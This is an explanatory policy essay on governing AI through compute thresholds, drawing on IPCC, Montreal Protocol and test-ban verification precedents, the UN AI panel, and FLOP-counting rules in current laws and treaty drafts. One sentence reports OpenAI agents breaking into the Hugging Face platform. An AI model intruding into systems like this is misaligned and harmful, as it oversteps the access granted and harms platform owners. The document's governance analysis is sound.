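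The authors answer to the member governments, most visibly in the last week of the work, when delegates approve each long report's summary for policymakers. They do this line by line and by consensus, with the authors in the room. Delegates can soften or delete a sentence, but they cannot insert one that contradicts the underlying chapters, because the authors can refuse it.

Governments find it harder to dispute a sentence in a negotiation once they have approved it in a scientific report. In December 2015, the parties to the UN climate convention asked the IPCC for a report on warming of 1.5 °C. The report, delivered in October 2018, found that the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 to stay near that limit. That December, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the climate conference "welcome" the report, but three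 years later all parties accepted the Glasgow Climate Pact, which included the 45% figure.

Line-by-line approval also lets delegates remove findings they dislike. In Berlin in 2014, they struck out charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, partly because some developing countries feared that negotiators would use the groups to assign them new duties. The charts remained in longer documents that fewer people read. Under the same procedure, delegates might well cut from a summary on compute the sentence stating that three quarters of the known total is in the United States.

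### Advising on feasibility: the ozone panel

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under Article 6, the parties must review these limits at least every four years with the help of expert panels. One of these, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), advises on whether substitutes exist, what they cost and how soon industry could switch to them. Governments nominate TEAP's members, and the parties appoint them at their annual meeting for terms of up to four years. TEAP answers to that meeting. Many members of TEAP and its committees have worked for companies that make or use the chemicals.

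TEAP's forerunner affected the treaty in less than two years. In 1989 it reported that industry could cut the main ozone-destroying chemicals by about 95% by 2000, and in 1990 governments replaced the Protocol's 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. Ministries could not have worked this out alone. Engineers in electronics companies knew which alternatives would clean a circuit board because they had tried them.

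TEAP's terms of reference don't allow it to recommend policy, but it regularly recommends quantities. When a government asks to keep using a banned chemical for an essential purpose, TEAP checks the request against criteria that the parties adopted in 1992. The use must be necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and there must be no feasible alternative. TEAP then proposes an amount in tonnes, and the parties decide. Experts without a policy role can therefore propose a figure if governments have already agreed on the test it must meet, and they could advise on a compute threshold in the same way.

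### Designing verification early: the seismologists

In July 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could share seismic data, which can reveal an underground nuclear explosion. Governments appointed the experts, who reported to the conference. Multilateral talks on a treaty banning all nuclear tests did not begin until January 1994. The conference told the group not to judge whether its system would be good enough to verify such a ban. That restriction let American and Soviet seismologists work together while their governments disagreed about whether to have a ban.

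The group tested its design three times. In 1984, 37 countries exchanged basic measurements, such as the arrival times of seismic waves, over the network that weather services use. In 1991, participants sent full recordings to four experimental data centres. The last trial began in January 1995, when negotiators were already working on the treaty, and ran continuously through a single centre near Washington.

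The negotiators put much of this design into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which provides for 50 primary seismic stations, 120 auxiliary ones and an international data centre. They still argued for months about on-site inspections and which states had to ratify. The treaty has never entered into force because several of those states have not ratified it, which technical expertise could not have prevented.

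An earlier effort, made without any trials, had gone badly. In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries agreed in less than two months on a network of about 180 control posts. Within half a year, the United States produced data from new underground explosions suggesting that the network would be much worse at telling explosions from earthquakes than the scientists had assumed. The Soviet Union suspected a political manoeuvre, and the technical agreement never recovered its authority.

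Eighteen years of preparation would be far too long for compute, because the largest training runs are growing so fast. But a compute group could probably run a first trial within a year of its first meeting, since it would mostly use records that companies already keep and would not have to wait for countries to build stations.

### How the UN's AI panel differs

Like the IPCC, the Panel assesses existing research, but governments do not approve its text. Its findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), and its secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

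Governments had some say in choosing the panel's members. In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly told the Secretary-General to hold an open call and recommend 40 people, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation and no UN employees. Candidates had to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and members must continue to do so. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports more than 2,600 candidates. The final list includes two Americans and two Chinese nationals. Members serve in a personal capacity for three years, until February 2029, and have promised not to take instructions from any government.

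The Assembly had created the Panel without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States demanded a vote on its members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 member states did not vote. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. Ukraine objected to the Russian member, whom its delegate linked to the management of a state-owned bank. The United Kingdom voted in favour but urged the Panel's members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement.

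Because it does not need government approval, the Panel can work much faster than the IPCC. It first met in March 2026. At the launch of the preliminary report in July, co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist, said the members had written it in about a month and a half, according to a United Nations transcript. On 21 September the Panel followed with a short brief on the OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. The United Nations says the first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

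The drawback is that no government is committed to what the Panel writes. An American negotiator who dislikes a finding on compute can reply that the United States never accepted it and voted against the people who wrote it. The members negotiate with each other, and Ressa described the preliminary report as "the minimum we all agree on". So the text has already lost some of its sharper claims, as an IPCC summary does, but without the government approval that an IPCC summary receives.

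### Could the Panel recommend a compute threshold?

The Panel could not propose a number under the plain words of its mandate, which require its reports to be "non-prescriptive". At the launch, a reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the Panel's role. He later added that recommendations would politicise its work and damage its ability to supply evidence. Ressa, the other co-chair, said that the Dialogue in Geneva would do the prescribing the following week. But the Dialogue has no power to prescribe anything either, so no UN body currently has the job of proposing a number.

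The Panel could still report evidence about thresholds, such as estimates of how many training runs exceeded 10²⁵, 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP in a given year, and how many of the most capable models fell below each figure. Reporting that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have covered 15 of the 20 most capable models (the numbers are invented) would be a finding, while saying that states should adopt that threshold would be a recommendation.

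The Panel itself has come close to making recommendations. In the preliminary report from the United Nations, it calls structured dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "critical" and a UN platform for it "one promising option". It also writes that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. But a specific threshold would be more conspicuous, because any company could immediately tell whether it was covered.

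TEAP's practice offers a way around this. The Assembly could, for example, ask which compute threshold would cover at least 90% of the models that reach an agreed level of capability while placing duties on no more than 30 developers. Governments would have chosen the aim, and the Panel could answer with a number or report that none meets both conditions. In the preliminary report, the Panel says it is ready to take on new tasks from member states. It considers the evidence on whether AI governance instruments work to be thin and plans a brief on the subject, which could include compute thresholds. Delegations could formally raise the question when the Panel's co-chairs brief the full Assembly, which they do up to twice a year.

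Even experts who only report evidence have to define their terms, and definitions can favour some parties over others. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticises the Panel's definition of AI for leaving out the people who develop and train the systems. He traces the wording to earlier OECD and EU definitions, and expects policies based on the report to repeat the omission. A definition of "training run" could have the same fault if it described only chips and operations, because it would not settle who must report when one company owns the chips, a second rents them and a third pays for the model.

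### What delegations lack and what developers keep

The Panel finds that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in AI and adapt their rules. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. A small mission in New York may have one diplomat who covers AI along with several other subjects.

Delegations also lack a common vocabulary. At a February 2026 meeting of ambassadors, officials and experts, participants said the lack of shared definitions of "harm", safety thresholds and evaluation methods was a major gap, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). So two delegations can both support a "safety threshold" while one means an amount of compute and the other means a test result.

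Better-trained diplomats would still have little independent data on the safety of AI models. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and the Panel reports that they largely design the methods for evaluating their own models' safety. Some laws require disclosures, but government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. In medicine and aviation, by contrast, independent assessment is standard. Several leading developers also hold back models that exceed a certain level of risk, but they set that level themselves, without outside verification.

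The same dependence affects the arithmetic of a threshold. The earlier example of 40,000 chips running for 90 days gave 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on the assumption that the chips reached 40% of their top speed. At 30% the total would be

40,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 7.8 million ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is below the 10²⁶ threshold. An outsider might learn the number of chips from a press release and estimate the dates from the power demand. Utilisation, the figure that decides the case here, is in the developer's own records.

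The Panel has no right to see such records. It works from published research, and asking it for a more precise report would not change that.

### Remedies, and who might capture them

The quickest remedy is to lend technical staff to delegations. The Panel suggests technical secondments for regulators, and foreign ministries could use them too. An engineer who spends a year with a delegation can explain why two FLOP totals differ, or notice that a proposed definition would exclude half of the relevant runs. Small states could share an adviser, perhaps one for the whole Caribbean. The risk is that the engineers with the right experience work for the companies the text would regulate, and expect to return to them. Borrowing staff from universities and public research laboratories is safer, though they have usually not managed a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

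AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, have staff with some of that experience. The Panel mentions building more national and regional institutes. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that Secretary-General Guterres has encouraged experts from the institutes and from leading AI companies to engage with the Panel. One weakness of using the institutes as advisers to a negotiation is that each answers to its own government. Their international network does not include China. Few developing countries have an institute, and a delegation from a country without one would be taking advice from another party to the talks.

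Critics can already point to industry's presence on the Panel, since one member, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind. In The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, she urges scientists to invest in understanding what is known and calls investing in fear "not that helpful". It is hard to infer much about industry capture from what individual members say. Barral's remarks could be read as a company playing down the danger of its product, but Ressa, who has spent years criticising technology companies, also complained at the same event about talk of killer robots.

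The stronger objection is that a company that supplies the only records on a question can influence the answer by choosing which records to send, even if it has no one on the drafting team. TEAP had some protection against this because makers of substitutes gained when a chemical was banned, so they had good reason to contradict a producer who claimed that a phase-out was impossible. The leading AI developers have fewer rivals with a reason to contradict them on compute reporting, since most of these developers would have to report. The nearest equivalents are probably universities and small companies, which would stay below the reporting threshold and lose nothing if larger firms had to disclose more.

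Unequal representation is a separate problem, and seats only partly solve it. According to the United Nations Foundation, nearly half of the Panel's members come from developing regions, but Africa accounts for only around 2% of AI research. Participants at the Foundation's meeting wanted broad expert input but also thought, based on the experience of other scientific panels, that a small writing team with real authority works best. If that team consists of whoever has the most free time and the best-funded research assistants, it will predictably overrepresent wealthy countries. Paying members for their time would help, as would the IPCC's practice of publishing every review comment with the authors' reply, because a scientist in Dakar could then see why her objection was rejected.

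The Panel's funding raises the same suspicion on a larger scale. The Assembly gave the Panel no new budget, and its secretariat thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy, for contributions without which the Panel could not have done its work. This doesn't show that the donors influenced the text, but the work could stop if a few of them lost interest.

Unlike secondees, a standing technical group on compute could keep its knowledge from one negotiation to the next. It could also concentrate on one subject, whereas the Panel covers seven domains, from agriculture to child safety. The political case for such a group improved slightly in September 2026, when 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control and indicated that an independent supervisory body was needed. Guterres drew attention to a call for states to explore an institution that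 could set standards, enable verification and convene governments "when capability thresholds are crossed". Those thresholds concern what models can do, so the group's supporters would have to explain why measuring compute is a useful first step. The US government would probably call the group another overreach.

The group would achieve little without protected access to company data. One workable arrangement is for a developer to open its records to a public body in its own country, such as a safety institute. That body calculates the FLOP total by the group's method and passes on only the total, the margin of error and any difficulties it met. The training data and the code never leave the company. A second body, from another country and acceptable to the company, repeats the calculation in case the first favours its own industry. Companies would still choose which runs to offer, and would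 presumably offer those with the most orderly records. This matters less in a trial of a counting method than in a search for violations.

The most sensible division of work leaves the science to the Panel and the measuring to a small technical group. If the Panel had to bargain with companies over data or propose terms to governments, it would risk the independence that makes its findings useful.

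### A draft mandate for a technical group on compute

The General Assembly could create such a group by resolution. The operative paragraphs might read as follows.

The General Assembly could establish a technical group to develop and test methods for measuring the computing power used to train civilian AI models. The group would not assess whether States should limit such use. It would study how a developer should count the FLOP in a training run, and how far apart the totals are when two competent teams work from the same records. It would also examine which records a reviewer needs to see and which a developer can keep confidential, what reporting would cost a developer, and what help a State with few technical staff would need to review a report. For each year since 2024, it would count the training runs that exceeded 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and the most capable models that fell below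 each figure. The Secretary-General would appoint 24 members from nominations by States, with at least four from each of the five regional groups and no more than two of the same nationality. Current employees of companies that develop AI models, design AI chips or rent out computing power could not be members. These companies would be invited to give evidence, which the group would publish with its replies, except for commercial secrets. The group would accept no money from them, but States and foundations could make voluntary contributions, which it would disclose. States and developers would be invited to arrange for the examination of at least ten completed training runs, each by two public bodies from different States. Those bodies would share with the group only the totals, the margins of error and the reasons for any discrepancy. The group would deliver an interim report by 30 September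 2027, for the review of the Global Digital Compact, and a final report by 30 June 2028, when its mandate would end unless the Assembly renewed it.

The restriction in paragraph 1 follows the one placed on the seismologists. It lets a government that opposes any limit on compute send an expert without conceding anything. The word "civilian" avoids a dispute about defence, although the limit on military subjects in resolution 79/325 applies only to the Panel and the Dialogue.

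Paragraph 3 is stricter than the ozone panel's rules and would deprive the group of some knowledge, because nearly everyone who has carried out the largest training runs works for the companies it excludes. Former employees could still serve, and paragraph 4 lets the group question current ones. A delegation that considers the exclusion too strict could admit company engineers as members but keep them out of the drafting.

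The deadlines are tight. If the Assembly adopted the text in March 2027 and appointments took two months, the group would have about four months before its interim report, roughly as long as the Panel had between its first meeting and its launch. The interim report could probably answer only question (a), based on a few runs. If the largest American and Chinese developers refused to take part, the group could begin with open models whose makers publish their training records. Those runs are well below 10²⁶ FLOP, but the group could use them to test whether two teams using the same method arrive at the same total.

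## Writing a compute threshold that states can apply

A technical group can show how closely two teams agree on a FLOP total, but negotiators must decide which operations count toward it, over what period to add them up, who must report them, and what happens when a total crosses the threshold. Public debate is mostly about whether to set the threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, but the definitions deserve as much attention because they can also determine whether a model crosses it.

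### Two ways to estimate training compute

A developer can estimate training compute from the model or from the hardware. The estimate from the model is

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which a developer cuts the training text. The 6 comes from the way a neural network learns. To predict the next token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 4 × 10¹¹ parameters that learns from 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens therefore needs

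6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is roughly the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. Call it the example model.

The formula greatly overstates compute if N includes parameters that the model doesn't use for each token. Many recent models contain several specialised parts and use only a few of them at a time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. 6ND gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if N is 37 billion and 6 × 10²⁵ if N is 671 billion. The 37 billion figure is the right one, but a text that says only "parameters" leaves room to argue for either, and the results differ by a factor of eighteen.

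The estimate from the hardware uses the formula behind the earlier examples:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

A company with 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, can run 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at 40% utilisation. At that rate it reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and could train the example model in a little over ten days.

The two methods can give different totals for the same training run. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed, which can add up to a third to the work the chips do. 6ND excludes this repeated work, while a hardware estimate may include it, so the example model could come to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by 6ND and 4.8 × 10²⁵ by the hardware estimate. Either method is defensible, but if the text doesn't specify one, each developer will presumably pick whichever gives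 the lower figure. Asking for both estimates is better than specifying one, because a reviewer can then ask about any large gap between them.

### What belongs in the total

Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. An Nvidia H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. If a treaty converted all operations into 16-bit equivalents, an 8-bit operation would count as half, and a developer could halve its total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, prevents this by using either the 16-bit equivalent or the plain number of operations, whichever is higher. California's law counts "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't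 lower its total by calculating with whole numbers.

The compute used in reinforcement learning is harder to count. In this phase, which comes after the model has learned from text, the model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Generating an attempt takes about 2N operations per token, and learning from it takes about 6N more. Suppose the example model generates 2 × 10¹³ tokens of attempts and learns from all of them. The learning adds 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the generation another 1.6 × 10²⁵. The model's total is 8.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP without the generation and 10²⁶ with it, so under a threshold of 10²⁶ the developer has duties only if the rule counts generation.

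People disagree about which compute to count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that some want to count only pre-training, the first and usually largest phase of training. Others would add the compute used to improve the model afterward, or even the compute used to run it. Counting only pre-training made sense when it used nearly all of the compute. Now it would give developers a reason to shift compute to the later improvements, which would go uncounted and already account for much of the recent progress.

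Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for some purpose, raises the opposite problem. If its compute is added to the original total, a university that spends 10²⁰ FLOP adapting the example model becomes responsible for a model of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with all the duties of a large company. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the EU AI Act, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the example model that is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far beyond a university's means.

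Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and set a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for fine-tuning models that predate the treaty. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and people have downloaded many of them. A treaty could not recall those copies, but it could try to stop large improvements to them.

Distillation trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". Training a student with 10¹⁰ parameters on 10¹³ tokens written by the example model takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 2% of the teacher's total, though the student may gain much of the teacher's ability. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, counts the teacher's compute too. The technical *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, his 2025 essay on preventing superintelligence, include in a model's training compute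 every computation that could have affected the result, such as preparing the data and training any model that wrote some of it.

That is logical but hard to apply. The student's developer may have bought access to the teacher from a rival that keeps its training compute secret. Much new text on the web also comes from AI models, so almost any developer trains partly on the output of other developers' models. Aguirre stops the count wherever a human has significantly changed the material, which would be difficult to establish for a trillion web pages. A cruder rule that covered only models trained mainly on the output of one identified large model would miss some cases, but officials could administer it.

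The last item is whether to count failed experiments. A developer might train ten versions of a model at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP each and keep the best. Aguirre would leave out versions that people reviewed and discarded, so the total would be 3 × 10²⁵. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes large searches over training settings in its definition of a training run, which might bring the total to 3 × 10²⁶. This broader count describes what the developer can do. A threshold for models should probably use the narrower count, which describes the model better, but include any discarded version whose output helped to train the final model.

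### Over what period, and for whom

If the threshold applies to each run separately, a developer can stop at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, save the model, and start a "new" run from the saved copy the next day. The threshold therefore has to count all the compute used to train a model, however long the breaks. Drafters could also set a limit on the total compute a developer uses in a calendar year. This would count restarts, discarded versions and distillation within one company, but it would also cover firms that train many small models and never come close to training a dangerous one.

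A treaty can require notice before training starts, because developers reserve chips months ahead and know roughly how large a run will be. Notice at release comes too late to address the risk that the model is stolen or how the company uses it internally. But a developer may extend a run that is going well, so the treaty also needs a second deadline for runs that cross the threshold unexpectedly.

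A treaty binds states, and each state must impose the resulting duties on someone within its jurisdiction. Suppose a French company hires an Indian contractor to train a model on chips in Texas, which an American firm owns and a Singaporean firm rents out. The company that directs the training and decides what to do with the model is the natural one to report, because only it knows the model's purpose and the total compute used. The data centre's owner knows how many chips were used and when. If only one of France and the United States has joined the treaty, a rule that applies only to the developer's home state or only to the data centre's host state could miss this training run. Making both states responsible closes that gap, and the duplicate forms this produces seem acceptable.

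Some laws also exempt companies with low revenue. This protects start-ups, but it can also exempt a new laboratory that raises billions from investors and trains a very large model before it sells anything. Training above the compute threshold costs so much that nearly every small business already falls below it. An international text can therefore omit the revenue exemption.

### The laws of the EU, California and New York

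Three laws now impose duties based on a FLOP total. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Threshold | Other conditions | What crossing it triggers | The example model (3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None, but the Commission can designate models below the line | Notice to the Commission within two weeks, then testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Covered, unless the provider rebuts the presumption |
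| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | A public report on each new model and incident reports within 15 days; large developers also publish a safety framework | Not covered |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | More than $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | Not covered |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk that could spread across the EU market. The company can present evidence that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The company that made the example model would have to notify the Commission, and could then argue that the model is ordinary by the standards of late 2026. That argument would have a fair chance on the merits, which suggests that the threshold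 is out of date.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, identifies three assumptions behind the European rule: that training compute can be reliably measured or reported, that 10²⁵ FLOP separates riskier models from safer ones, and that it will continue to do so. He considers all three doubtful. He also cites a study that recommends raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it regularly. If the Commission followed that advice, the special regime would no longer cover the example model, and all three laws would use the same number.

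The American laws contain no presumption for a developer to rebut. In California, a developer that uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model must publish and report certain information. The total includes the developer's own later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the example model could still cross the threshold after its release. To cross it through pre-training alone, the model would have needed 4.2 × 10¹³ tokens at its original size, almost three times as many as it was trained on.

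New York's legislature first passed a more complicated text in June 2025. That version required a model's training to cost more than $100 million, and also covered models distilled from a covered model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the law close to California's. The cost test was sensible for one jurisdiction, but it would work poorly across countries, because chip and electricity prices differ between Virginia and Inner Mongolia, and exchange rates change.

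The US executive order of 2023 also set a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A specialised model can be dangerous at a size that would be harmless in a chatbot, so a treaty could list a few such fields in its technical annex, each with its own lower threshold.

All of these laws set regulated thresholds, and none bans a model because of its size. Each leaves the developer to calculate its own compute total because, as Ansari points out, no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to confirm it.

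### Why treaty proposals differ by a factor of 1,000

Treaty proposals have gone much further. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four give thresholds, and all four include a strict one that triggers a ban. The other four focus on verification methods and don't specify a threshold.

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues is the strictest of the four. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" for large training runs. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) aims to prevent superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, for 20 years. Aguirre gives his figures in *How to not build AGI*, the chapter of Keep the Future Human that his appendixes belong to.

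| Proposal | Regulated threshold | Strict threshold | Limits on hardware speed | The example model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for further training of existing models | Monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100 chips | Banned |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Banned |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, ban above 10¹⁹ | Needs a licence |
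| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | Reporting above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ban above 10²⁰ | Must be reported |

The table needs two qualifications. Koopmanschap and Barten classify 10²⁵ FLOP as a ban proposed in the pause-button paper, which Koopmanschap co-wrote with Al Ramiah and others. But Al Ramiah and colleagues mention the figure as one that regulatory proposals often cite, and describe it as a ceiling that triggers "higher scrutiny" when a developer crosses it. A delegate who quotes it as a proposed ban could be challenged. Koopmanschap and Barten also describe Aguirre's lower threshold as a licensing rule, but in his chapter he asks for reports at that level and ties licences to what a model can do.

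The strict thresholds range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of 1,000. The company with 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation would reach the lowest in about seven hours and the highest in about 290 days. The lowest would stop nearly all serious work on general-purpose models, while the highest would not have stopped anyone when it was proposed.

The difference comes mostly from the bans' different aims. Scher and colleagues want to halt the growth of AI capabilities, possibly for decades. They argue that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system and that setting the threshold too high could lead to human extinction, so they set it below the level at which they expect danger. They also want a margin for better algorithms, because the estimate they use has the compute needed for a given ability falling by a factor of three each year. Their threshold is below the training compute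 of several strong 2025 models, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. They accept this, citing the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great powers scrapped dozens of warships they already had, though their proposal would let existing models stay in use.

Aguirre gives the cap a much narrower purpose, as a backstop against a runaway to superintelligence. He would regulate lesser systems through licences, safety standards and strict legal liability for developers. A cap with that purpose can be set above all existing systems, and he chose 10²⁷ FLOP because it was larger than any training run up to that time. He also counts compute used for teacher models and data preparation, which produces larger totals but explains only a small part of the thousandfold gap.

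The lower figure also has to fit the hardware rules. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, because very few individuals own that many and smaller clusters would be extremely hard to find. They calculate that 16 such chips, working with 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, take 7.3 days to reach their monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban starts. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore break the reporting rule quickly, but not the ban. If the ban started at 10²⁷ FLOP, the authorities could safely leave much larger clusters unmonitored.

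A proposal's threshold also depends partly on when it was written. In 2023, Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* recommended a moratorium above 10²⁴ FLOP, arguing that the vast majority of AI development needed far less. They put the same figure into treaty language in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, with regulation from 10²¹ FLOP upwards. Bilge had once proposed a ban above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Scholefield and colleagues. When Miotti and Bilge wrote *A Narrow Path* together, they set the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP. They still feared superintelligence, so the growth of ordinary training runs probably explains some of the increase. It is much harder to persuade governments to adopt a ban if its threshold is below the compute used to train last year's products.

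The requirements attached to a regulated threshold vary just as widely. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, Scher and colleagues would have developers hand over their training code, give supervised access to all their data, and use only techniques on an approved list. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. Aguirre would begin with good-faith quarterly estimates. The taxonomy calls both "regulated thresholds", although a company that would hardly notice Aguirre's requirement might leave the business over the stricter rules. The United States has shown little interest in even voluntary forms, so only requirements close to Aguirre's look possible in a UN text soon.

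### Does training compute track danger?

The main objection to compute thresholds is that training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, and a worse one to how dangerous it is. A good deal of evidence supports this objection. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI released it about six months later and it did better on most tests. OpenAI had focused on reinforcement learning on a smaller model instead of a larger round of pre-training. Epoch did not expect this to become the norm, and thought training compute would probably rise again with GPT-6. Even so, a threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

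Scher and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B as near the frontier in 2025, but both models fall below the compute threshold in European law and the higher ones in American laws. The small OLMo model mentioned earlier fits the same pattern.

The link between compute and ability rests on "scaling laws", regularities that researchers have observed across many models. As a developer adds compute, the model's errors in predicting text fall along a fairly smooth curve. According to Scholefield and colleagues, some researchers stress that these are observations, not laws of nature. The curve is also a poor guide to particular skills. A regulator can't use it to predict whether the next model will be able to help someone make a pathogen, because that depends on what the model was trained on and what tools it can use. Even Aguirre, who wants a hard cap, calls compute a proxy for capability,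 which is in turn a proxy for risk.

The compute used to run a model after training, known as inference, weakens the link further. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and do better the longer they reason. Two companies with identical models can therefore get different results if one can afford more chips per question, and a threshold on training compute doesn't capture that difference. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft concentrates on training and that controlling inference would require more invasive measures.

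Aguirre tries to cover inference with his cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s on how fast a system computes its outputs. In his appendixes he approximates this rate by the total speed of the cluster that runs the model. By that measure, a cluster the size of Colossus, whose top speed is twice the cap, could exceed it just by answering questions about cooking from millions of people. The worrying case is a cluster that puts that much compute into a single task, or into many copies of a model working together. To tell these cases apart, an inspector would need to know what the chips are doing, which is much more information than the compute total needed for a training threshold.

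Defenders of thresholds reply that the number was never meant to measure risk. Scholefield and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from earlier work, call it an "initial filter" that picks out the models worth examining. Similarly, a tax office can look closely at every large cash transfer without accusing anyone of fraud. On this view, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are not a serious problem for thresholds, since a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would very probably select both, and later tests could establish which was more capable.

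The reply answers the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models well, provided that the examination requires little effort. Little is lost if the developer of the example model has to fill in a form and run a few weeks of tests, and the model turns out to be ordinary. The number of models is also manageable, since even a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have selected no more than about 100 models in total by mid-2025.

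The defence of a compute threshold as a filter is much weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody has a reason to examine a model that the filter misses. Lowering the threshold helps up to a point, but creates more paperwork. The European approach, which lets officials designate a smaller model on other grounds, targets the problem better, although someone must first notice that the model is unusual.

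The filter argument doesn't support a strict threshold either, because a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP prohibits training based on the FLOP total alone, without any examination of the model. Supporters of a ban have to argue instead that the danger is great enough to justify stopping many harmless models to stop one fatal one. Scher and colleagues argue this, and whether they are right depends on how likely one thinks extinction is, which no way of counting operations will settle. Delegates who hear the filter argument used to support a ban should point out that it only defends rules that select models for examination.

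The alternatives to compute also have problems. The number of parameters is easy to state but doesn't reflect how much a model was trained. Data quality has no standard measure, and architecture is hard to quantify. Capability is the best candidate, and Scher and colleagues say they would prefer it. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, and forecasts of a new model's capabilities are unreliable. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests cover only the dangers somebody has thought of.

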